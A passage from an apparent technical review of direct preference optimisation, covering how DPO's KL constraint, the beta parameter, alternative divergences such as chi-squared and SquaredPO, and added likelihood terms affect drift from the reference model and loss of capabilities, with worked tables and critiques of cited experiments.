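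Invalid labels were almost absent early on, peaked at 19.6% partway through training and then became less common, while wrong-category errors kept increasing. Final accuracy ranged from 48.8% to 76.9% across runs that differed only in their random seed, so a single run could have given a very misleading estimate of the capability loss.

### A collapse that was only a change of format

Partway through training, exact-match accuracy on the extraction task averaged only 0.616, mainly because the model had started to write the section as "1" where the reference had "Item 1". When Yuan compared only the section's number and letter, accuracy was 0.988, slightly higher than before training. In one run, this correction removed 69 of 72 apparent errors.

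Yuan introduced the more lenient rule after seeing the problem in a pilot, which can be a way of explaining away a bad result. But he settled on the rule before the main experiment, and "1" clearly refers to the same section as "Item 1". The format change could still matter to a developer whose software expects the exact text, but that would take a small fix to the software, whereas a model that had lost the ability to find the section would need retraining.

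Yuan recorded the analysis plan in June 2026, but the repository became public only in October and no independent party confirmed the dates, which weakens the preregistration. Two of the eight runs also repeated the pilot. Without them, the changes are −0.21, −3.33 and −32.50 points, and the three verdicts stay the same. Yuan had predicted in the plan that all three abilities would survive, so he had no obvious reason to shape the analysis towards the result he reports.

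### Why routing suffered most

In this experiment, the chosen answers ended training about as probable as they began, as the likelihood term was meant to ensure. At least 96% of the growth in the margin came from the rejected answers becoming less probable. Routing still lost 30 points, so stable probabilities for the chosen answers don't guarantee that a model keeps its other abilities. Yuan did not run the same training without the likelihood term, so it's unclear how much worse the losses would have been.

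The correct answers to the test questions also became less probable, but the size of the drop did not closely match the loss of accuracy. Their log-probability per token fell by 0.15 for extraction, 1.04 for tool calls and 1.47 for routing. The drop for routing was only 1.4 times that for tool calls, but the loss of accuracy was more than eight times as large. Part of the reason may be that a tool call has a fixed structure, which helps the model produce a correct call even when it is less certain of each token.

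Yuan suggests that routing suffered most because its one-label answers differ most from the long analyses preferred in most of the training pairs. Extraction answers are also short, yet extraction lost almost nothing, though at least 81 of its 160 questions were about a company and section also used to make the training pairs. The earlier SFT phase, with 862 examples, had taught the model routing labels and tool calls but not the extraction format, so the model may have lost recently learned habits more easily than older abilities. Three tasks are too few to tell which explanation is right.

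The experiment also shows that the margin is an unreliable warning sign. To save memory, Yuan trained the model with its weights rounded to four bits, and the final margin was about 7. When he combined the same trained parameters with the original, unrounded weights, the margin was about 3. A safety threshold based on the margin would therefore also have to specify the numerical precision.

### Settings chosen for chat

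Meng and colleagues tuned the learning rate and other settings for each method and reported the best results, using chat benchmarks as their main measure. The GSM8K scores in their table therefore come from models selected mainly for chat performance. A setting with a slightly lower win rate might have preserved much more mathematical ability, but the table doesn't include such settings.

Tuning for benchmark scores can favour a weaker constraint. On Mistral-Base, Meng and colleagues found that a smaller $\beta$ could raise the AlpacaEval 2 win rate even though the model moved further from the reference. They suggest that staying close to a weak reference model may not be worthwhile. A large $\beta$ worked better in some other settings, including Llama-3-Instruct. Tuning can also favour longer replies. CPO beat SimPO on Arena-Hard with one of the starting models, and its replies were on average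 50% longer. Meng and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard favours longer replies because it has no length penalty.

Newer methods still adjust the constraint to improve preference learning. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) changes $\beta$ during training to keep DPO's training signal from weakening. It lowers $\beta$ when the average margin in a batch rises above a target and raises it when the margin falls below. On Llama-3-8B, this increased the length-controlled win rate from 19.2% to 22.7%, while three predetermined schedules for $\beta$ reached at most 20.3%. The adjustment depends only on the margin, so it would not respond if the model were getting worse at arithmetic.

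## Does DPO's KL constraint keep the model near its starting point?

DPO's loss contains no KL term, although it is derived from an objective that has one. The method is constrained under ideal conditions, but with real preference data the model can move far from the reference model while the loss falls.

### When the derivation holds

If a dataset compared every pair of possible answers to a prompt, and people labelled each pair so often that their votes matched the Bradley-Terry model exactly, DPO would trade reward against divergence just as RLHF does. The loss would set a finite target for the gap between any two answers' log-ratios, equal to their difference in reward divided by $\beta$. Because probabilities sum to one, these gaps would determine the probability of every answer, and the only solution would be the optimum of the KL-penalised objective.

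But real datasets usually contain only two answers to each prompt, so most gaps have no target. Each pair also tends to have only one label. The loss for that pair is the same as if everyone preferred the chosen answer, so it is lowest when the gap is infinite, whatever the value of $\beta$.

In practice, developers stop training long before that, often after one pass through the data at a low learning rate. A DPO model may therefore stay close to its reference, but mainly because the training was short.

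### A penalty on two answers gives the same loss

The KL penalty in RLHF is a sum over all possible answers. Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss stays the same if the penalty sums only over the answers in the dataset and the reward is unchanged.

To see why, let $t=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, so that $\log t$ is the log-ratio $\rho$. At the optimum, moving a little probability from the rejected to the chosen answer must leave the objective unchanged, which requires

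$$r(x,y_w)-\beta(\log t_w+1)=r(x,y_l)-\beta(\log t_l+1)$$

Only the two labelled answers appear here, and both penalties cover them. Rearranging the equation gives the difference between their rewards, which is all the Bradley-Terry model uses. The loss is the same whether or not the penalty also covers other answers.

It makes a large difference to the solution, however. If unseen answers carry no penalty, the best model moves probability to the unseen answer with the highest reward, $\hat r$. When that reward is at least as high as those of the labelled answers, each labelled answer ends up with

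$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\hat r}{\beta}-1\right)$$

The exponent is then at most −1, so the probability of every labelled answer, including the chosen one, falls to at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its reference value.

The table works this out for a prompt with three possible answers and $\beta=1$.

| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum, penalty on all answers | Optimum, penalty on labelled answers only |
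|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 1 | 0.5 | 0.617 | 0.184 |
| Rejected | 0 | 0.3 | 0.136 | 0.041 |
| Unseen | 1 | 0.2 | 0.247 | 0.775 |

In both solutions, the chosen answer's log-ratio is exactly 1 higher than the rejected answer's, so the DPO loss is the same. But the KL divergence from the reference is 0.07 nats in the first solution and 0.79 in the second.

Pipano and colleagues consider their assumption mild because a dataset rarely contains the best possible answer to a prompt. That seems right for essays and conversation. The assumption also holds for most mathematics problems, since it only requires another correct solution with the same reward. It can fail when the chosen answer is the only correct one, such as a single letter on a multiple-choice test.

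A factor of $1/e$ is only the minimum drop, and researchers have measured larger ones. With $\beta=0.01$, if the best unseen answer's reward is just 0.1 higher than the chosen answer's, the exponent is −11 and the chosen answer becomes about 60,000 times less probable.

The proof shows which solutions the loss permits, but not which one training will reach. DPO has no information about the rewards of unseen answers, so it can't steer the model towards the best of them. Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe optimal solutions, not how the optimiser reaches them.

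### Measuring drift takes samples from the model

Estimating the KL divergence requires answers sampled from the model being trained. A fixed dataset doesn't contain these answers, so offline training can't measure the divergence as the model changes.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024; a different group from the developers of PRO) use the idea of coverage to examine the consequences in *The Importance of Online Data*. A reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ covers another model $\pi$ well if it gives reasonable probability to whatever $\pi$ would write. Formally, the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ must stay below some constant for every answer.

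DPO provably needs global coverage to be sure of finding the best model, which means the coverage bound must hold for every model that training could produce. RLHF needs the bound only for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference, because it samples from the model during training and penalises it for moving outside that region.

Without global coverage, DPO can produce a model with infinite KL divergence from its reference. This happens if the model starts to write an answer that the reference would never write. DPO doesn't prevent this because no pair in the dataset contains that answer. Real language models give every string some probability, so the divergence stays finite, but it can still be huge. For example, an answer might have 20 tokens, each with a reference probability of 0.001. If training leads the model to write this answer half the time and halves the probability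 of everything else, the divergence is about 68 nats, but the DPO loss doesn't change.

Song and colleagues propose a remedy called hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from answers the model generates during training. The estimate requires only the answers' probabilities under the two models, so it needs no labels or reward model. On a summarisation task, HyPO had a higher GPT-4-judged win rate and a lower KL divergence than DPO. It also beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Generating the answers takes extra computation, which is part of what DPO was meant to avoid.

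Lowering the probability of both labelled answers can help the model find a better answer if what it learns from the pair carries over to similar text. If it doesn't carry over, DPO may raise the probability of a bad answer instead.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

In RLHF, overoptimisation means the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. DPO has no separate reward model, but its log-ratios serve as the reward, and it fits them to the same limited data.

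Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO, IPO and SLiC for overoptimisation on models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but lacked the computing power to test larger ones. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), reports consistent overoptimisation in all three methods at different KL budgets (amounts of divergence from the reference model). IPO has a finite target for the margin, so such a target is evidently not enough to prevent overoptimisation.

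Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that overoptimisation occurs because existing methods make poor use of the data, not because the data contain too little information to avoid it. In their view, the KL divergence does not penalise answers enough when the data barely cover them.

Suppose the reference gives an answer a probability of 0.001 and the trained model gives it 0.5. This answer contributes about 3.1 nats to the KL divergence. An answer ten times rarer under the reference would contribute only about 1.2 nats more, although the data would provide much less evidence about its quality. Even RLHF's measured penalty has this weakness. Song and colleagues calculate that a model within 1 nat of the reference could give an answer a probability of 10% when the reference gives it a probability about 22,000 times lower.

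Huang and colleagues add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of the ratio:

$$\chi^2\text{ penalty}=\frac12\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,(t-1)^2$$

The same answer contributes about 125 to this penalty, or about 1,250 if it is ten times rarer. The resulting method, chi-squared preference optimisation ($\chi$PO), changes one line of DPO.

Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data $\chi$PO needs to match a good model depends on how well the data cover that model. For methods without $\chi$PO's protection, it depends on the worst-covered model that training could produce. The guarantee also means that the model $\chi$PO produces is never much worse than the reference model. The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and they prove that no method can offer the same guarantee for preferences in general.

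They also prove that adding a likelihood term to DPO doesn't provide this guarantee for models that resemble real language models. This is a worst-case result, so we can infer little from it about how much such a term helps in a typical training run.

### Replacing the KL divergence

Pipano and colleagues put DPO and $\chi$PO into a common framework, in which the penalty is $\beta\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)f(t)$ for some function $f$ and the margin is $\beta f'(t_w)-\beta f'(t_l)$. The KL divergence corresponds to $f(t)=t\log t$.

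| Method | $f(t)$ | Score of an answer in the margin, divided by $\beta$ | Ratio $t$ at which $f$ is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $t\log t$ | $\log t$ | 0.37 |
| $\chi$PO | $\frac12(t-1)^2+t\log t$ | $t+\log t$ | 0.57 |
| SquaredPO | $\frac12(\log t)^2$ | $(\log t)/t$ | 1 |

The last column matters if the penalty covers only labelled answers. With $t\log t$, the penalty on such an answer is lowest when its probability is 37% of the reference value. The penalty is negative there, so it rewards the model for moving away from the reference. If the penalty covered all answers, this reward could not outweigh the penalty for raising the probabilities of other answers.

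SquaredPO, which Pipano and colleagues propose, removes this gain because its $f$ is lowest when the probability hasn't changed. They prove that a minimum at 1 or above is necessary to resist displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

The scores in the table show how each method restrains the model. In $\chi$PO, the $t$ term makes an answer's score rise quickly as the answer becomes more probable than under the reference. The margin therefore becomes large sooner, and the loss gradient shrinks. But when $t$ is close to zero, the score is almost the same as in DPO, so $\chi$PO does little to stop a rejected answer's probability from falling.

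SquaredPO restrains falls in probability much more than DPO does. If a rejected answer becomes 100 times less probable while the chosen answer's probability doesn't change, the margin at $\beta=0.01$ is 4.6 and the loss is nearly zero. The same fall in DPO gives a margin of only 0.046. A fall in the chosen answer's probability also raises the loss much more in SquaredPO. But the score peaks at $t=e$, so the chosen answer can add at most 0.0037 to the margin at this $\beta$. Nearly all of the margin has to come from making the rejected answer less probable.

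To test the method, Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with a better and a worse summary of each. They tracked the 92,900 chosen summaries in the training set. Of those that became less probable in the first epoch, 99.99% became even less probable in the second under DPO, compared with 10.91% under SquaredPO. In a second test, with Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct and UltraFeedback, the figures were 93.72% under DPO and 25.56% under SquaredPO.

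These percentages don't show how many summaries lost probability in the first epoch or how much they lost. Chosen summaries still lost probability under SquaredPO, but the most extreme drops disappeared. The difference from DPO grew with further training.

The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's summaries to those of the starting model, on 512 held-out posts.

| Epochs | SquaredPO | $\chi$PO | DPO |
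|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

The model trained with DPO became much worse than the starting model, while the one trained with SquaredPO did not. The order after four epochs also matches the order of the minima in the previous table. But a win rate of 51% means that SquaredPO hardly improved the model. It may have avoided damage by changing the model very little, and these results don't show that it could learn more without causing damage. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO, so better results may be possible.

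The three methods were compared on general benchmarks only after one epoch, when DPO had done no visible harm. Their length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2 were between 29.2% and 29.6%, and their scores on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, were between 7.90 and 7.93 out of 10. Whether SquaredPO preserves mathematical or coding ability in longer training remains untested.

### Two readings of $\beta$

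In the derivation, $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty for diverging from the starting model, so a small $\beta$ means a weak constraint. Wang and colleagues instead treated DPO's small $\beta$ as softening the push against rejected answers, though not enough. Both descriptions are right, but for different stages of training.

Let $d=\rho_w-\rho_l$ be the gap between the two log-ratios before multiplication by $\beta$. The loss pushes the two answers apart with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta d)$:

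| $\beta$ | $d=0$ | $d=3$ | $d=10$ | $d=30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0049 | 0.0048 | 0.0043 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.043 | 0.027 | 0.0047 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.00005 | almost 0 |

The push is ten times stronger with $\beta=1$ than with $\beta=0.1$ at the start. The two are equal at a gap of about 3.1. By a gap of 10, the push has almost vanished with $\beta=1$, but with $\beta=0.1$ it is still more than half its initial strength. A small $\beta$ therefore pushes less in the first steps but eventually lets the answers move much further apart. If 95% of labellers prefer the chosen answer, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.9 with $\beta=1$ and 29 with $\beta=0.1$.

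The gentler start may also matter less than it appears from the table. Most developers train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying every gradient by the same constant has almost no effect. The difference in how soon the push fades remains, and it supports the interpretation in the derivation. The constant does matter if the objective includes a likelihood term, because $\beta$ then sets the strength of the ranking loss relative to that term.

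The scaling also makes margins hard to compare between experiments. Yuan used $\beta=0.5$, so a margin of 7 meant a gap of 14 nats per token. The probability of each rejected token, relative to the chosen answer's tokens, was therefore about 1.2 million times lower than under the reference model. With $\beta=0.1$, the same gap would have given a margin of 1.4.

### What sweeps of $\beta$ show

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports the most detailed sweep of $\beta$, training Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B at 13 values from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run started from the base model and lasted 200 steps, with four preference pairs per step. Pollanen calls a larger $\beta$ stronger "alignment pressure". A larger $\beta$ does push the model harder at the start of training, but in DPO's derivation it means a stronger constraint keeping the model near its starting point.

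The main tests were 14 short probes of logic, arithmetic, output format, negation and resistance to false claims. The score is the per-token log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, so a positive score means the model assigns a higher per-token probability to the right answer. The table shows part of the results for Mistral-7B.

| $\beta$ | Logic | Arithmetic | Format | Negation | DPO margin |
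|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | 2.81 | 4.44 | 4.25 | 1.4 |
| 0.002 | −0.64 | 2.75 | −0.13 | 5.12 | 3.8 |
| 0.008 | 0.16 | 2.67 | −1.11 | 3.61 | 7.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 2.75 | −0.90 | 3.66 | 5.3 |
| 0.02 | −0.02 | 2.67 | −1.17 | 3.17 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | −0.38 | 2.47 | −1.24 | 2.02 | 8.3 |

Arithmetic hardly changed, while format and negation were worse at high values of $\beta$ than at the lowest. Logic was positive only at $\beta$ values of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, and slightly negative at 0.009. Pollanen compares this narrow band to a phase transition, such as water freezing.

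The evidence for the band is weak. The logic score is an average over three questions, and at $\beta=0.01$ the model got two of them wrong. Across five random seeds at $\beta=0.006$, the score's standard deviation was about 0.13, as large as most of the differences that define the band. Pollanen acknowledges that the sign can change between seeds.

Qwen1.5-7B changed smoothly over the same range. In Llama-2-7B, logic scores stayed negative and varied little, but their correlation with the DPO margin was −0.91. Models with larger margins did worse on logic, which is a good reason not to choose a model by its margin, although a strong correlation can come from small but consistent changes. For Mistral-7B, the correlation was +0.27.

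The sweep doesn't show which models moved furthest from the reference, because Pollanen reports no KL divergences. If the reported margin includes the factor $\beta$, as DPO's margin does, the gap in log-ratios between chosen and rejected responses was about 2,800 nats at $\beta=0.0005$ and 83 at $\beta=0.1$. The model with the smallest $\beta$ would then have separated the training pairs most, yet it still scored best on format and arithmetic.

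Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K was highest at $\beta=0.02$. Pollanen takes this as a sign that benchmarks can hide damage to reasoning. Pollanen describes the logic scores at that setting as strongly negative, but the table gives −0.02. The GSM8K score at $\beta=0.002$ was zero, which Pollanen treats as missing data.

Pollanen also tested whether lowering $\beta$ can undo damage. Five runs used $\beta=0.01$ for 200 steps, and five used 0.02 for 200 steps and then 0.01 for 200 more. The average logic score was 0.29 in the first group and −0.12 in the second. Pollanen attributes the difference to the higher $\beta$, but the second group also trained for twice as long. A third group trained for 400 steps at 0.01 would have distinguished between these explanations.

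The addition experiment by Hiss and colleagues suggests the opposite, since accuracy fell much less with $\beta=5$ than with $\beta=0.1$. That experiment used noisy labels and much larger values of $\beta$, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

### Changing the constraint without retraining

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, approximate different values of $\beta$ without repeating the original training. Their parameter $\lambda$ divides $\beta$, so a larger $\lambda$ weakens the KL constraint. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the reference model, $\lambda=1$ gives the trained model, and values above 1 go beyond the trained model in the same direction. In the earlier two-answer example with $\beta=1$, setting $\lambda=2$ raises the better answer's probability from 64% to 83%, as training with $\beta=0.5$ would.

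For a real language model, they mixed the logits of the two models at each token, which is only an approximation, and trained a new model to imitate the mixture. They started from DeepScaleR and the model it was trained from, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Other researchers had made DeepScaleR by reinforcement learning on 40,000 mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, and the average length of the MATH-500 solutions.

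| $\lambda$ | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Tokens per MATH-500 solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 30.00% | 80.23% | 4,699 |
| 0.5 | 38.33% | 83.70% | 3,734 |
| 1 (DeepScaleR) | 37.50% | 85.20% | 3,030 |
| 1.5 | 41.25% | 85.20% | 2,982 |
| 2 | 37.50% | 84.98% | 2,897 |
| 5 | 31.25% | 83.95% | 2,844 |
| 10 | 29.58% | 81.58% | 2,713 |

Accuracy rose and then fell as the constraint weakened, and most of the gain was lost at $\lambda=10$. The location of the peak is uncertain because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 37.50% and 41.25% is about one problem. The original training rewarded mathematics, so even a model that moves in a useful direction can move too far from the reference. DPO on chat data does not reward correct mathematics, so the best distance could be shorter there.

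They also applied the idea to chat models trained with DPO, using an extra layer that lets the user set $\lambda$ while the model runs. With Qwen2.5-7B, raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 2 increased the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.2% to 31.0%. But the score for the second turn of MT-Bench conversations fell from 7.53 to 5.58, below the 7.01 of the SFT model. Mixing two complete models at $\lambda=2$ gave 8.28, so the extra layer, rather than the weaker constraint, probably caused the drop.

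### Training with and without a reference model

If the reference model doesn't keep the trained model close to it, removing it from the loss might do little harm. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a loss similar to DPO's. The goal was to make a model's judgments agree with its own answers. If the model gives one answer a higher probability than another, it should also give "Yes" a higher probability when asked whether that answer is correct. The loss compares the probability of the same word after two different prompts, whereas DPO compares two answers to one prompt.

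The study compared how well models trained with and without a reference term could still produce correct answers. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, multiplied by 100. A correct answer counts as 1 if its first token is the model's top choice, one half if it is the second, and so on.

| Task | Gemma-2-2B: before | No reference | With reference | Llama-3.2-3B: before | No reference | With reference |
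|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 52.8 | 9.6 | 45.4 | 47.3 | 47.6 | 33.2 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 79.0 | 52.9 | 67.3 | 80.5 | 78.5 | 77.9 |
| Categories of objects | 19.4 | 22.1 | 17.8 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 10.4 |
| Synonyms in context (SWORDS) | 17.9 | below 1 | below 1 | 23.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The reference term helped Gemma more than Rodriguez and colleagues suggest when they call its overall effect "neutral to negative". Without the term, Gemma's score on general knowledge fell from 52.8 to 9.6, and adding it prevented most of that loss. On the same task, the term lowered Llama's score by 14 points. On synonyms, both models' scores collapsed with or without it.

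These mixed results make sense if the reference model changes which pairs the loss emphasizes rather than how far the model can move. Without a reference, a pair the model already ranks correctly by a gap of 5 gets a weight of 0.007 at $\beta=1$, and a pair it ranks wrongly by the same amount gets 0.993. With a reference, every pair starts at a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5. Training then puts less weight on reversing the model's existing rankings and more on widening gaps that are already correct. The same is true of DPO. Which pattern does less damage will depend on the model and the pairs.

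## Does training on the chosen answers as well protect capability?

A likelihood term adds the SFT loss on the chosen answer to the ranking loss, which penalizes lowering that answer's probability. In one experiment on school mathematics, a model trained with the term scored 11 points higher than one trained with plain DPO. But most such experiments test the skill that the chosen answers teach, so they provide much less evidence about a model's other abilities.

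### How the term fixes the level

With a likelihood term of weight $\alpha$, the DPO loss for one pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\rho_w-\beta\rho_l)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The second part depends only on the chosen answer's own probability, which the ranking part leaves open.

The next table uses the earlier prompt with three possible answers. The last column shows DPO-Positive, a variant explained below, with its penalty weight set to 5. In all cases, $\beta$ is 0.1.

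| State of the model (chosen, rejected, unseen) | Negative log-likelihood of the chosen answer | DPO | DPO plus likelihood term, $\alpha=0.2$ | DPO-Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.69 | 0.693 | 0.832 | 0.693 |
| Both labelled answers fall (0.05, 0.03, 0.92) | 3.00 | 0.693 | 1.292 | 1.426 |
| Rejected answer falls further (0.05, 0.001, 0.949) | 3.00 | 0.537 | 1.137 | 1.179 |
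| Unseen answer keeps its share (0.7843, 0.0157, 0.2) | 0.24 | 0.537 | 0.586 | 0.537 |

Plain DPO gives the last two states the same loss, but adding the likelihood term gives them different losses. If the term's weight is above about 0.07, the third state has a higher loss than the starting point.

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives a similar example. The DPO loss reaches zero while a third answer has a probability of 0.8, but the SFT loss is still well above zero.

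With the term, the loss is lowest when the model gives the chosen answer a probability of one. This removes the ambiguity, but SFT has the same solution, so the model depends, as in SFT, on the quality of the answers it imitates.

### DPO-Positive penalises only a fall

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) proposed a more selective term in *Smaug*. They were concerned about likelihood displacement in pairs that differ in only a few tokens. Their method, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty from the margin when the chosen answer becomes less probable than it was under the reference model:

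$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho_w-\rho_l-\lambda\max(0,-\rho_w)\big]\Big)$$

If the chosen answer's probability is at or above its reference level, the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. Below that level, the upward push on the chosen answer is $1+\lambda$ times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one.

In the earlier example of gradient entanglement, a step of plain DPO changed the chosen answer's log-probability by $1-1.2$, or −0.2. With the penalty active, the change is $(1+\lambda)-1.2$, which is positive for any $\lambda$ above 0.2.

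DPO-Positive still doesn't fully prevent the chosen answer's probability from falling. The penalty is inside the sigmoid, so a large enough fall in the rejected answer's probability can offset it. With $\lambda=5$, if the chosen answer becomes ten times less probable, the loss returns to its starting value once the rejected answer has become about a million times less probable. The gradient that raises the chosen answer's probability also shrinks as the margin grows, because the same sigmoid scales it.

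*LookAlike* (2025), a study of how to generate plausible wrong options for multiple-choice math questions, says DPO-Positive helps only on pairs that differ in many tokens. That would be surprising, since Pal and colleagues designed it for pairs that differ in few. *LookAlike* also argues against adding an SFT loss to DPO, because the two gradients can conflict, and instead alternates between SFT and DPO by batch or epoch. This gave more consistent results on its task than either combined loss. Some conflict is unavoidable, however, because the added term protects the chosen answer by counteracting part of the push against the rejected one.

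### DPO with a likelihood term on correct solutions

The best-known test of the simpler design is in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, by Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that sorted UltraFeedback pairs by quality. They started with Llama-2-70B-Chat, a 2023 model, and had it write 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem. Solutions with the right final answer could be used as chosen answers, and those with a wrong final answer as rejected ones. This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.

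Their loss adds the negative log-likelihood of the chosen solution, divided by its length, to the DPO loss. They tried weights of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 and used 1 throughout. They repeated the experiment on ARC-Challenge and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows test accuracy after one round of training.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
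| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with likelihood term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

On GSM8K, the combined loss beat DPO by 11.3 points and SFT by 7.9, so both the DPO and SFT terms contributed. On MATH, it beat SFT by only 0.9 points, so most of the gain there may have come from imitating correct solutions.

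The fourth row is the best evidence that the likelihood term helps a model keep an ability as well as learn one. SFT had raised the model's MATH score to 16.8%, but DPO then lowered it to 10.5%, below its level before SFT. On GSM8K, DPO removed about half of the gain from SFT. Running SFT first therefore does not remove the need for the likelihood term during preference training.

Pang and colleagues also tracked the probabilities of the training solutions. On GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less probable under DPO and more probable with the added term, while the margin between chosen and rejected solutions grew in both cases. SFT alone made both chosen and rejected solutions more probable, which may be why it did worse than the combined loss. But on MATH, accuracy fell under plain DPO even though the chosen solutions became slightly more probable, so a falling probability for chosen answers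 can't explain that loss.

Three more rounds, each with new solutions from the latest model, raised GSM8K accuracy to 81.6%. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after a second round, so the new solutions mattered more than the number of pairs.

Pang and colleagues point out that both solutions in their pairs were reasonably probable because the model had written them, and that the term may not be necessary for answers from other sources. They also trained and tested on the same kind of problem each time, so their results don't show whether a model trained on GSM8K solutions keeps its ability to write code or follow instructions.

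Chen and Yuille found a benefit of similar size in newer and much smaller models. When they removed the SFT loss from their method for training agents, accuracy on a tool-use benchmark fell by 14 to 18 points, to 72.5% for Qwen3.5-2B and 62.5% for Gemma3-4B, and results varied more between random seeds. This experiment also measured the skill that the models were being trained on.

### Why a weak term can still work

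Dividing the likelihood term by the answer's length greatly weakens it. For a solution of 200 tokens, a weight of 1 on the per-token average equals a weight of 0.005 on the total log-probability. The DPO loss's gradient with respect to that total starts at a magnitude of $\beta/2$, which is 0.05 for the $\beta$ of 0.1 that Pang and colleagues used on GSM8K.

The balance changes during training because DPO's push fades and the likelihood term's doesn't:

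| Gap between the log-ratios | DPO's push | Likelihood term's push | Likelihood push as a multiple of DPO's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.0047 | 0.005 | 1.05 |
| 60 | 0.00025 | 0.005 | 20 |

The multiple in the last column plays the same role as $\lambda$ in DPO-Positive. In the gradient example, the chosen answer stops losing probability once this multiple exceeds 0.2, which happens at a gap of about 11. Its probability would fall a little at first and then recover, assuming the two gradients keep the same lengths and angle. With DPO-Positive, the gradient that would raise the probability again vanishes along with DPO's own gradient.

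A likelihood term with a fixed weight therefore comes to dominate the loss in long runs. This protects capability if the chosen answers are good, but causes overfitting if they aren't.

### The likelihood term as a guard against an unreliable reward

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, gave the term a theoretical justification. Many reward functions fit a finite set of preference pairs about equally well, and some of them give high rewards to answers that appear in no pair. A model that trusts one of these rewards can drift towards bad answers. The proposed remedy is to judge each candidate model by an unfavourable reward function that still fits the data:

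$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r}\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{base}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}}(r)\Big\}$$

Here $y$ comes from the candidate model $\pi$ and $y_{\text{base}}$ from a baseline distribution. The chosen answers are a natural baseline. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the preference pairs, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the reward function is chosen to disfavor the model.

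This looks impossible to train directly, but it reduces to a familiar loss in three steps. The order of the maximum and the minimum can be swapped under certain conditions. For any fixed reward function, the best model is then the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, and the best value of the reward minus the KL penalty is $\beta\log Z(x)$. Finally, writing the reward in terms of that model makes $\log Z(x)$ cancel, which leaves

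$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{base}}\mid x)\big]$$

plus a constant. The second term is the SFT loss on the baseline answers. The intuition is that an unfavourable reward function makes the baseline answers look good compared with whatever else the model might write, and the best response to such a reward is to imitate them.

Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting model is almost as good, by the true reward, as any other model whose answers the data cover well. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ pairs. The guarantee needs the following conditions:

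- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the true reward is bounded and belongs to the set of reward functions under consideration.
- The pairs cover the answers of the model used for comparison. They don't need to cover every possible answer.
- The set of reward functions is compact and satisfies a condition close to convexity, so that the maximum and minimum can be swapped.
- Training finds the exact optimum.

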